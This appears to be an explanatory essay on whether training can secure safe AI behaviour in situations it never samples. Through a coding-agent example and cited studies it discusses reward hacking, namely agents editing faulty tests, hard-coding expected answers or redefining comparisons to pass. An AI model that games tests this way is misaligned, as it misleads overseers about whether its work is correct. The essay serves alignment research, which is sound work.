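# If training cannot select for exploits in unsampled situations, can it secure safe behavior there?

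## Training, sampled situations and the coverage argument

The behavior of a modern AI system comes mostly from training. Developers run a neural network through a great many situations, score what it does, and adjust its internal numbers to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. The scoring is never perfect, and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have long worried that a capable system might exploit the flaws. The coverage argument, which addresses one form of this worry, is that training cannot optimize a model to exploit a flaw in situations that training never samples. The symmetry argument, a reply to it, is that for the same reason training cannot enforce honest or otherwise safe behavior in those situations either.

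### What goes into an update

A policy is the trained model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A situation is everything the model receives before it acts. For a language model working on a computer, this includes the prompt, the session history, the available tools and the state of the files. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in situation s and depends on the model's parameters θ, often many billions of numbers.

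To adjust the parameters, developers need a score. When a model learns to predict text, the score is a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. In reinforcement learning the model acts, and a reward function returns a number for what it did, high for good. The gradient records how much the score would change with a tiny change in each parameter, and a gradient update moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the update after N attempts is

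θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

sᵢ and aᵢ are the situation and the action on attempt i, Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and η sets the size of the step. Each term raises the probability of the action the model took, in proportion to the reward that followed. Later methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) still add up terms over attempts, but they compare each reward with a baseline, so that attempts with below-average scores become less likely. They also limit how far one update can move the policy.

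The index i runs only over attempts that took place, so a situation that never came up contributes no term, whatever the reward function would have returned there. Suppose two reward functions agree on everything that comes up during a training run and differ widely everywhere else. If two runs, one with each function, start from the same parameters and use the same random draws, their first batches of attempts are identical. The rewards are then identical, so the first update is too, and so is the second batch, and so on to the end of training. The two runs produce models with exactly the same parameters.

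That result concerns where updates come from. Their effects reach further, because one set of parameters serves every situation, and a step computed on one situation can change what the model does in others that training never touched. (An action the model never tries in a situation that does come up is a separate case.)

### A coding agent and a faulty test

A coding agent is a language model that can read and write files and run programs. Suppose developers train one with a reward of 1 when all of a project's tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is a fair measure for most tasks, but one task contains a mistake. Its specification requires a function to return 5 for a certain input, while a test checks for 6, so no correct program can pass.

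The agent can open the test file, change the 6 to a 5, and collect its reward. This is an exploit, behavior that earns a high score under a flawed reward but that the designers do not want. The agent can instead stop and report that the task is impossible as specified, and get a reward of 0. Reporting is the safe behavior here. "Safe behavior" covers whatever designers want for safety's sake, including honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown).

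Researchers have built this situation many times. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns existing programming tasks into variants that no legitimate solution can pass. *Truthgate* (2026) describes how frontier models often pass them anyway by modifying the tests, writing code that special-cases the expected answers, or redefining the comparison operator. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a miniature version with twenty small Python tasks. Each has five tests, four of which agree with the specification and one of which contradicts it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The instructions forbade the agents to modify, delete or bypass tests. They also told the agents to write ABORT, with an explanation, if they could not complete the task as specified,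 so the safe behavior can be counted.

Editing the test file is also just the crudest of several related exploits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) groups it with changing fixtures, skipping tests and altering expected outputs. It separately lists code that fits only the visible tests, an exploit that requires no tampering. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' pass rates on visible tests with their pass rates on hidden tests that combine the same features the way a real user would. Every frontier agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

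All of these measurements were made on finished models, so we can't tell from the behavior alone whether a model met faulty tests during training and earned reward by editing them, or never met one and edits them anyway. This difference matters for the coverage argument, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that partway through training, the agent edits the tests in 1 percent of tasks like the one above and reports the problem in the other 99 percent. If training samples 1,000 attempts at such tasks, about ten will earn reward by editing the tests, and each of those adds a term that makes editing more likely. Over many rounds, the 1 percent grows. Now suppose the developers had checked the tasks beforehand and removed every one with a faulty test. The reward function would be just as flawed, but no update would contain a term for editing a faulty test.

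### Turner's case against robust grading

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave the coverage argument its strongest form in two 2022 essays, *Reward is not the optimization target* and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He was arguing against the view that training searches through all possible policies and ends at the one with the highest reward. If that view were right, a flaw in the reward function would be dangerous in whatever situation it occurred. The highest-scoring policy for the coding agent edits the tests whenever it cannot pass them honestly, so a search that found the global maximum would find that policy. A definition by Evan Hubinger, which Turner quotes, likewise requires a reward function to be right everywhere. It calls an objective "outer aligned" if all models that are optimal under it, with perfect optimization and unlimited data, are aligned.

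Turner calls the resulting demand robust grading. In the strategy he describes, designers capture what they want very closely in a grading procedure, train a system with it, and get the system to care only about high grades. Such a system will search every plan it can think of for one whose grade is too high. Turner is 95 percent confident that any such procedure will have inputs that fool it, because the space of plans is exponentially large, the system searching it may be superintelligent, and real tasks have no crisp definition. He also points out that nobody has written a safe objective of this kind even for making diamonds or putting a strawberry on a plate, though such simple goals should have been easier if the trouble came from the complexity of human values. He takes this failure as a sign that the demand itself is misplaced, and he would drop it.

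Turner's alternative starts from the update. He compares loss to a chisel because each gradient changes the network a little, and the loss need not resemble the intended result any more than a chisel must look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is wrong as a statement of what the trainer wants, yet it works. On this view, one should judge a reward function by the updates it produces during training, not by whether its highest conceivable value lies somewhere terrible. In a discussion of these ideas, Turner said that what counts is the reward on "realized datapoints". Designers may still have to reward with great care every situation the system meets, until it is smart enough to steer its own training, but he regards that as an entirely different undertaking from a guarantee across all counterfactual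 plans.

For the coding agent, careful reward in the situations that arise means going through the training tasks, fixing the faulty tests and watching for edits. Robust grading is much harder, because it requires a test-based reward that no program or change to the file system could ever exploit.

Turner explains the mechanics with a network that learns to play Pac-Man. It gets negative reward for bumping into ghosts and positive reward for bumping into dots, and the updates come from this record of its own play. The network has no access to the reward function. Turner notes that overwriting the function's code after each update and restoring it before the next would make no difference to the trained network.

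Some theorems seem to count against Turner's argument, because they prove that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms arrive at an optimal policy. Turner considers value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If there is an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the planet, its value spreads back through the table until the best policy at home is to set out and fetch it. The guarantee depends on updating every state, and for algorithms that learn from experience it depends on trying every action repeatedly. An agent in the real world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so real agents do not explore like that, and Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to them.

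This is reassuring only to the extent that training avoids situations where the flaw would be rewarded. Turner acknowledges that if a system presses its own reward button while exploring, the reward will make it more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can model what pressing it would do. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be making the test files read-only.

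In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that one can usually arrange this. He argued that limited exploration will teach a system to pursue the task rather than the reward only if the two coincide perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Where they differ in ordinary training data, ordinary updates will favor the reward. Steven Byrnes replied that the two might agree closely enough in early examples for the system to settle on the task, and that a system which later understood its own training might then avoid experiences that would change its goals. He may be right, but the coverage argument alone doesn't establish this claim about which goals systems acquire. Coding is a good example for Christiano's side, because editing a test can earn reward on hard tasks even after the impossible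 ones are screened out.

Turner called control over how an AI generalizes the bottleneck of the whole problem, and he did not think that the absence of an update determines what a model will do. The coverage argument removes one reason to expect exploits, the supposed search for a global maximum, but it gives no other basis for predicting the model's behavior.

### Reward hacking and the narrower claim

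In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from sampled rewards and do not plan with a learned model of the environment. He wrote about the essay again in December 2025 because people kept asking him whether the spread of reward hacking in language models had refuted it.

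Turner answered that the phrase covers two different things. In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to get a high-scoring output, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program. Turner holds that nearly all the behavior seen in language models is specification gaming, and he grants that it happens often. He says the 2022 essay was about reward optimization. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward modifying its own reward function. The model almost never did so in about 33,000 trials.

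The distinction is useful but not always easy to apply. One reader brought up a model that was told to make a computation fast and overwrote the timer to show zero. Is the timer part of the reward function, or one of the things the reward function measures? Another reader chose the second because a timer is like a camera, but conceded that there would be edge cases. Edited tests seem to be an edge case.

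In 2022, Turner argued that a system early in reinforcement learning would have learned nothing about reward, so thoughts about reward were unlikely to be among the first things that training strengthens. But language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and he no longer endorses the argument. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

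The restatement concedes a lot in the case of the coding agent. The designers were originally worried about the agent editing the tests or hard-coding their answers, and this exploit is harmful whether the agent values the number or only wants the tests to pass. The restatement gives no reason to think that gaps in coverage have kept this behavior rare. The coverage argument still holds, but it predicts gaming wherever training sampled tasks that rewarded it. It is a reason to expect gaming to be rare only if training sampled no such tasks, and coding agents have probably been trained on many.

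The essayist Gwern objects that the claim fails even for the methods to which Turner limited it, because a model can learn to pursue reward internally. Gwern gives the example of a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network that is trained with REINFORCE and receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever, out of a habit that reward once strengthened rather than in pursuit of reward. Suppose the same algorithm instead trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, and that this network sees its past rewards while the reward moves back and forth. When the reward moves again after training, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times, say five, and then switches, although its parameters are frozen. REINFORCE does no planning itself, but it has produced a network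 containing a procedure that tracks where the reward is and pursues it.

If Gwern is right, we can't conclude that a model has no tendency toward an exploit just because no update ever rewarded it. A coding agent that had learned, over thousands of varied tasks, to work out and do whatever gets a submission accepted could edit the first faulty test it met, even with no updates on faulty tests. The recurrent network did need training in which the payoff moved, and Gwern does not claim that every policy turns out this way. He says it depends on the variety of the data, the size of the model and the amount of computation, all of which are high for language models.

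## The symmetry argument, premise by premise

If a model can have a tendency toward an exploit that no update ever rewarded, then missing updates do not rule the exploit out. The symmetry argument adds that they do not rule safe behavior in, either. Safe behavior also has to come from somewhere, and if training never computes a score in some situation, the score does nothing to hold the model to safe behavior there. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion that cuts both ways:

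1. A policy's training score is an average, over the sampled situations, of the reward that its actions earn there.
2. Two policies that act alike in every sampled situation therefore have the same training score.
3. For any policy that behaves safely in the unsampled situations, some other policy acts exactly like it in the sampled ones and takes the exploit in the rest.
4. So the training score gives training no reason to end at the safe policy rather than at its exploiting twin, and no reason to end at the twin rather than at the safe policy.

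In symbols, if training samples the situations s₁ to sₙ, the score of a policy π is

J(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) R(sᵢ, a)

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities it gives to actions in s₁ to sₙ, so changing what it does anywhere else leaves J the same. The coverage argument compared two reward functions that agree on everything sampled, whereas this argument compares different policies under one reward function.

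The first premise is a little too simple. An agent's actions help determine which situations it meets, so different policies can meet different samples. But given the same random draws, two policies that act alike in every situation training reaches will meet the same situations and earn the same score. Developers also often penalize large parameter values. This penalty doesn't depend on any situation, so it can distinguish between two policies that earn the same reward. It is one source of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to produce one policy rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

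The third premise requires a network flexible enough to hold both policies. Large language models very likely meet this requirement, because a model that can tell one kind of project from another can in principle behave differently in each.

### Eight situations, six of them sampled

Suppose that every task our coding agent receives contains a faulty test, and the agent must either report the fault or edit the test. The project is small or large, the code is in Python or Rust, and the agent works alone or with a user present, which makes eight situations. The developers train on six of them, leaving out the two with large Rust projects. This time human reviewers grade the agent, giving 1 for a report and 0 for an edit, and they make no mistakes.

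| Situation | In training? | Always-report | Edit-alone | Edit-with-user | Edit-both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Python, user present | yes | report | report | report | report |
| Small Python, alone | yes | report | report | report | report |
| Small Rust, user present | yes | report | report | report | report |
| Small Rust, alone | yes | report | report | report | report |
| Large Python, user present | yes | report | report | report | report |
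| Large Python, alone | yes | report | report | report | report |
| Large Rust, user present | no | report | report | edit | edit |
| Large Rust, alone | no | report | edit | report | edit |
| Training score | | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

All four policies have a perfect score, and they would still tie if the grading were flawed. If the reviewers had wrongly rewarded an edit in one of the six situations, all four would have scored 5/6. The tie also holds if the agent edits the test only some of the time. Let p be the probability that it edits the test in a large Rust project with a user present, and q the probability that it does so alone. Every pair of values from 0 to 1 gives the same training score. The four policies in the table are the cases where p and q are each 0 or 1.

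Suppose the developers had planned to grade large Rust projects with an automatic grader that gives a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass. Over all eight situations, edit-both would have earned 8 points and always-report 6. A search for the highest reward over all eight would have found edit-both, but the coverage argument is right that nothing in the actual training run favored it over always-report. Suppose instead that the careful reviewers would have graded the large Rust projects too. Always-report would then have earned 8 points and edit-both 6, but nothing in the actual run favored always-report over edit-both. The run is the same either way, because nobody ever computed a reward for a large Rust project.

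With two possible actions and k unsampled situations, 2ᵏ fixed policies match each training record. For thirty unsampled situations, that is more than a billion policies, and only one of them reports in all thirty.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The general form of this argument is older than the worry about AI systems exploiting rewards. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning methods by their off-training-set error, their error on cases outside the training data. Most learning theory counts error over all cases, including those the learner has already seen. Wolpert's measure fits our question better because we are asking about unsampled situations.

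The simplest version has a finite set of m cases, each with one of two labels. A target is a complete and correct assignment of labels. A learner is any rule that takes n labeled cases, with n smaller than m, and returns a prediction for every case. The theorem is that if we give all possible targets equal weight, then for every learner A and every such n,

E[off-training-set error of A] = 1/2

The proof is short when there are only eight cases. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and the learner must predict which are tasty. A target labels each of the eight bowls as tasty or not. After the learner has seen the labels of six bowls, four targets still fit. Whatever it predicts for the other two bowls, it gets both right on one target, one right on two targets and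 neither right on the last. Its error rates are therefore 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which average 1/2. The average is the same for every way of labeling the first six bowls, so it is also 1/2 across all 256 targets.

The full theorem lets the labels depend on the cases by chance. A learning problem is then a probability distribution D over pairs of cases and labels, S is a sample of n pairs drawn from D, and U is a uniform distribution over learning problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write the result as

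E over D ~ U and S ~ Dⁿ of L(A(S), D outside S) = 1/2

L is the probability of a wrong prediction on a pair outside the sample. Wolpert's original is slightly more general, because it allows any distribution over the cases themselves and takes the uniform average only over how labels depend on cases. It also requires a loss that counts each prediction as simply right or wrong. With squared error, Wolpert found that some learners do have an advantage. (A learner that always predicts one half, for instance, loses 1/4 each time, whereas one that guesses 0 or 1 loses 1/2 on average.)

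One notorious consequence concerns cross-validation, in which a researcher tries several learning methods on held-out data and picks the best. Anti-cross-validation means picking the worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, maintains that we cannot justify choosing one procedure over the other unless we assume something about the problems we will face.

The theorem does not imply that the coding agent will edit tests in half of all unsampled situations. It averages over different possible right answers for a fixed learner, whereas the coding agent's developers want a report every time and the unknown is what the trained agent will do. A training method that carries reporting over to large Rust projects makes no errors on the developers' target. Its average accuracy falls to 1/2 only if we give equal weight to three other targets, under which the developers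 would want the agent to tamper with tests in some or all large Rust projects.

Equal weighting has drawn criticism even in the theorem's original setting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that a uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next bowl is still fifty-fifty however many we have tasted. Wolpert replied in 1996 that anyone who uses a learning method must show that the world favors it. He also argued that the uniform distribution is not an odd choice, because it is the average over all the distributions one might assume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must himself justify the uniform distribution, as well as the assumption that any objective distribution over learning problems exists. By 2020, Wolpert was describing the uniform average as a tool for proving other results and denied advocating it. He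 still insists, reasonably, that anyone who says the world is not uniform must also say in which way it isn't, and show that the learning method suits it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that doesn't rely on an average. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is a problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, and the data cannot supply it. This is enough for the symmetry argument. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, similarly proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot link a good fit on the training set to low error outside it, so anyone who trusts a fitted model outside its training set is making an assumption about the physical world.

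*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that a particular assumption of this kind is usually correct. Its measure of the complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Data drawn uniformly at random almost never has a short program. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288. Real data is quite different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of tables from many fields.

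Networks also seem to favor simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data, such as airline delays, as images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned the correct labels more easily than random ones. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigned exponentially higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate. Even untrained language models with random parameters had some of this preference.

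This is a good answer to the claim that all learners are equal. In our example it would even favor always-report over edit-both, if a rule without an exception is simpler for the network than a rule with one. (Which policies really are simpler for a network is a matter of dispute.) The guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues derive from simplicity has a limited range, however. With probability at least 1 − δ,

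R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R̂(h) is the error of a trained predictor h on its n training cases, K(h) is a measure of its complexity, and R(h) is its expected error on new cases drawn the same way as the training cases. If the developers' procedure never draws a large Rust project, R(h) doesn't include errors on large Rust projects, so h could make many errors on them even if R(h) is small. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish learning problems on which a method generalizes poorly from test cases that come from outside the training distribution.

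### Grue and underspecification

Nelson Goodman found the same gap in everyday inductive reasoning in 1954. In Chart's (1997) version of the puzzle, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a thing is "grue" if it is green and was first observed before January 1, 2000, or if it is blue and was first observed on or after that date. Every emerald seen by the end of 1999 was both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the next emerald. Objecting that "grue" mentions a date doesn't help much, because one can define green using grue, a companion word "bleen" and the date. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it from past to future cases far more often. Philosophers went on arguing over which patterns we may project. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the no-free-lunch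 theorems bypass this question by covering every rule of extrapolation. Edit-both is a grue-like policy, with "large Rust project" in place of the date, but people still expect new emeralds to be green despite Goodman's riddle.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether real training runs end at different policies that fit equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained a model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, and then tested the resulting models on a different kind of data.

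D'Amour and colleagues begin with the standard model of an epidemic, in which an infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early data. A rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days and a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days both give growth of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5 percent in the second. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the initial guess for D determined the forecast.

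In the experiment closest to our table, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect an eye disease in photographs from several types of camera. Two of the networks differed only in the random seed of their final stage of training. On the four camera types used in training, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for both networks. On a fifth type, not used in training, the relationship differed visibly between them, although nothing in the results from the first four indicated that it would.

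Another experiment used BERT, an early language model from Google. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch, then gave each copy twenty different runs of further training on judging how similar two sentences are. The resulting predictors did about equally well on the ordinary test, with scores that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. They then measured how closely each predictor's associations between professions and gender matched US employment figures, and that correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So the training data and the ordinary test did not determine how strongly a model would rely on a gender stereotype.

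These results make the third premise more concrete by showing that rival policies occur in practice, but they don't show that anything can happen off the training data. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seeds averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, but was only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions. The training score had not fixed the accuracy on ObjectNet, so something else must have made the fifty runs come out almost the same. D'Amour and colleagues worked with models much smaller than current ones, and none of their tests offered a choice between safe behavior and an exploit, so we can infer little from their figures about how often a coding agent would edit a test.

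### Four cases

The coverage argument and the symmetry argument are easier to compare if we ask, for each situation, whether training sampled it and whether the reward is correct there, or would have been if training had sampled it.

| | Reward favors safe behavior | Reward favors the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Updates make safe behavior more likely | Updates make the exploit more likely, once the model tries it |
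| Unsampled | No update supports safe behavior, although the reward would have | No update supports the exploit, although the reward would have |

For the coding agent, a task with a faulty test and a reviewer who rewards honest reports belongs in the top left. If an automatic grader that only checks whether the tests pass replaces the reviewer, the task moves to the top right, where reward hacking grows. If the developers screen the task out of training, it moves to the bottom right. Turner stresses this last case.

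The bottom left receives less attention. Developers may have written an excellent rule for grading some situation, with full credit for honesty and a heavy penalty for tampering. If the situation never comes up in training, the rule has the same effect on the model as a terrible one would. So a good reward function is no reason to trust the model in situations where training never applied it.

A random gap in coverage usually removes more support for safe behavior than for exploits. Suppose the reward is right in 95 of every 100 situations and training misses ten of the hundred at random. On average, it misses 9.5 situations in which the reward would have supported safe behavior and 0.5 in which it would have supported an exploit. Developers do better if they remove only the wrongly graded tasks. But if they can recognize those tasks, they can often correct the grades and keep the tasks.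 The agent would then practice reporting faults, which it could not do with a training set that had none.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises of the symmetry argument imply that a gap in training coverage removes one reason to expect exploits there and provides no reason to expect safe behavior. It does not follow that we should expect safe behavior to fail wherever training did not sample, though this stronger conclusion is also called symmetry.

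Let g be the probability that the trained agent takes an exploit in an unsampled situation that offers one. The training score contains no term for that situation, so it is the same for g = 0, g = 0.3 and g = 1. The score therefore favors neither a higher g, as the coverage argument shows, nor a lower one, as the symmetry argument shows. Given only these two facts, g can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. To conclude that it is high, we need a further premise about how networks generalize to unsampled situations.

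We could add the premise that all the policies that fit the data are equally likely, but the result would then depend on how we list the options. In our table, equal weighting makes g equal to 1/2. With thirty unsampled situations, it makes the chance of an agent that reports in all of them less than one in a billion. But the agent could also hard-code the expected answer. If we list that action too, two of the three available actions are exploits, and equal weighting raises g to 2/3, although nothing about the agent has changed.

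The strong conclusion also proves too much, because it implies that coding agents should fail at new tasks. Two policies that behave identically on every training task get the same training score, even if one writes working programs for new specifications and the other writes nonsense. If we should expect failure wherever the score can't distinguish between policies, we should expect the nonsense. Yet coding agents are useful because they can handle projects they have never seen. So one can't infer failure from equal training scores. Their honesty may still not carry over, since skill at getting tests to pass by any means might carry over just as well.

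Contrary to the symmetry argument, a learning method can favor one solution over another even when their scores are equal. D'Amour and colleagues analyze a simple network where this happens. When it has more adjustable parameters than there are data points, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, but gradient descent that starts from zero always arrives at the setting with the smallest overall size. The setting it arrives at need not be a good one, though. They also show that a small shift in the inputs, aimed at one such network, could roughly triple its error while hardly affecting another network that did equally well on ordinary data.

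Coverage still matters under the weak conclusion, because it determines how much depends on g. Consider only the situations in use that offer an exploit. Let u be the fraction of them that are unlike anything training sampled, and e the rate at which the agent takes exploits in the others. Its overall rate is then

(1 − u) · e + u · g

Suppose training has brought e down to 0.1 percent and u is 5 percent. If g is 0, the agent takes an exploit in about 950 of every million such situations. If g is 1, it does so in about 50,950. Better coverage makes u smaller and brings these two figures closer together, but the developers still don't know where between them the agent falls. They can't learn this from the training score or from held-out tasks drawn the same way as the training tasks, since both mostly measure e.

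### Shah's objection to Turner

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a similar point with Turner in the comments on another of Turner's essays, which warns against building systems to seek high evaluations of their plans. Turner preferred a system that holds the right values itself. His example was a child whose mother has taught him to care about working hard rather than about her opinion of his work.

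Shah agreed that the risk disappears if the mother succeeds, but asked why she would. She might instead get a child who values challenges that call for hard work, and who signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The example has the same structure as the eight-situation table. In courses of ordinary difficulty, this child and the one she wanted behave alike, so she has no reason to treat them differently. They behave differently only in courses that neither had taken while she was teaching them.

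Shah's general claim was that an intelligent system's plans are strongly selected for something, and that the results are bad if that something is slightly off. If the system seeks good evaluations, the worry is that it will trick the evaluator. If it has values of its own, the worry is "what if the values / shards are different from what we wanted". ("Shards" are Turner's term for learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts.) Shah said one has to compare both worries to prefer one design, and Turner had discussed only the first.

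Turner disagreed strongly. He found arguments from selection vague, said they prove too much, and asked for an account of what happens mechanically inside the system. He also thought Shah was applying a double standard by asking how to instill the right values but not how to build a good evaluator and then get a system to care about it. Even if both of those steps succeeded, Turner argued, the system would still look for errors in the evaluations, whereas a system that truly cared about diamonds would make diamonds. Its values would not have to be perfect. In his view, values direct the search for plans and are not the target of the search, so a system with a somewhat weaker interest in diamonds would take them into account less often but would not build a world without any.

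Shah replied that he was worried about training that instills the wrong value, not about a missing piece of an otherwise good one. Suppose the trainers reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The system may then come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. Shah also argued that an evaluator need not be perfect, only good enough that the system can't exploit its remaining errors. Another commenter pointed out that Turner's essay was about how a system should make decisions and had set aside how to train it. Shah agreed but said the choice between designs depends on both.

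Shah's diamond pictures involve a wrong grade in a sampled situation, so an opponent could answer that the trainers should grade more carefully. His example of the overambitious student is harder to answer, because the mother may have judged every course correctly. Turner's reply about imperfect values is mainly about how much damage a small error would do. It may well be right, but it doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce the intended values, so it doesn't change g.

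Turner does not really dispute this, since he calls control over generalization the bottleneck. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* considers an AI that is rewarded whenever it makes someone smile. Turner thinks it is far from obvious that this must end badly, because the updates might build up a real concern for people. He imagines a critic objecting that not knowing the AI will fail doesn't make it safe, and that we need a tight story for why things will go well. He begins his reply by agreeing ("Well, yeah"). He expects that studying more closely how updates shape a network will yield useful findings fairly soon, but he doubts that researchers will have time to develop a theory precise enough to predict, from a network's design and training data, which concepts will drive its decisions.

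## Unsampled situations, rare situations and untried actions

Training can miss an exploit in three ways. The developers of our coding agent may have no large Rust projects, so the agent never works on one. They may have very few, say one task in 100,000. Or the agent may work on large Rust projects every day, with access to the test files, but never edit them. In all three cases, training may end without any update that rewarded editing a test in a large Rust project. A longer run of the same kind could easily produce such an update in the second and third cases, but not in the first, because the agent would still never see a large Rust project.

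People usually state the coverage argument for situations that never came up, but many of the examples are about actions the model never tried. In Turner's reward button example, the system could press the button whenever it is within reach, and the update hasn't happened only because the system hasn't pressed it. On the hard coding tasks that remain after developers screen out the impossible ones, the agent could likewise edit a correct test that its program fails. In the earlier table of four cases, updates strengthen an exploit in a sampled situation "once the model tries it", so we need to know how likely the model is to try it.

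Let f be the fraction of training attempts that occur in a given situation, p the probability that the model uses the exploit there, and N the total number of attempts. The expected number of times that training samples the exploit is N · f · p. If f is zero, this number is zero however large N is, but if f and p are small but positive, a large enough N makes it large.

For a language model, p is never exactly zero for an action that the setup allows. The network converts its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which always returns positive numbers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) draws the consequence that every finite response permitted by the generation rules has some probability, and that what matters in practice is whether it is large enough to show up in a limited number of samples. So "untried" means too unlikely to have turned up yet. (Making the test files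 read-only is different, because the action is then unavailable.)

### The gradient with two actions

Suppose the agent has only two actions in some situation, the exploit and a safe action, and the exploit earns D more reward. Let z be the agent's preference for the exploit, a number that training can raise or lower, with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The average reward J is the reward of the safe action plus pD. Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p),

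dJ/dz = p(1 − p)D

If D is 1, the gradient is 0.25 when the agent takes the exploit half the time, about 0.01 when it does so once in a hundred attempts, and about a millionth when it does so once in a million. Training therefore has the strongest effect on exploits the agent already takes fairly often and hardly any on those it almost never takes.

This is an average over what the agent might do, and a real run has to estimate it from what the agent did. The usual estimator, as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives it, is the reward minus a baseline b, multiplied by 1 − p if the agent took the exploit and by −p if it didn't. The expected value is

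p(R_exploit − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p)(R_safe − b)p = p(1 − p)D

The baseline b doesn't change the average gradient, but it changes how much each attempt contributes. When the agent nearly always acts safely, b is close to the reward for the safe action, so safe attempts contribute almost nothing. If the agent exploits once per million attempts, nearly the whole gradient comes from that one attempt, and a run that doesn't include it gets almost no push toward the exploit.

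Training sometimes gives a model no learning signal. Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO* that the signal is exactly zero if every attempt earns the same reward.

Earlier, Turner set aside convergence theorems because they require agents to try everything. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves one without that requirement. If each update follows the exact average gradient, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/(c²t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has. Turner's conclusion about real training runs still holds when the best-scoring action is an exploit, because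 the exact gradient includes the rewards of actions that a real agent has never tried. Also, if c is one in a million, the guarantee is not useful until t is around a trillion.

### How many attempts it takes

The chance that the agent takes the exploit at least once in N attempts at the situation is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Probability of the exploit per attempt | 100,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 10 million attempts |
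|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

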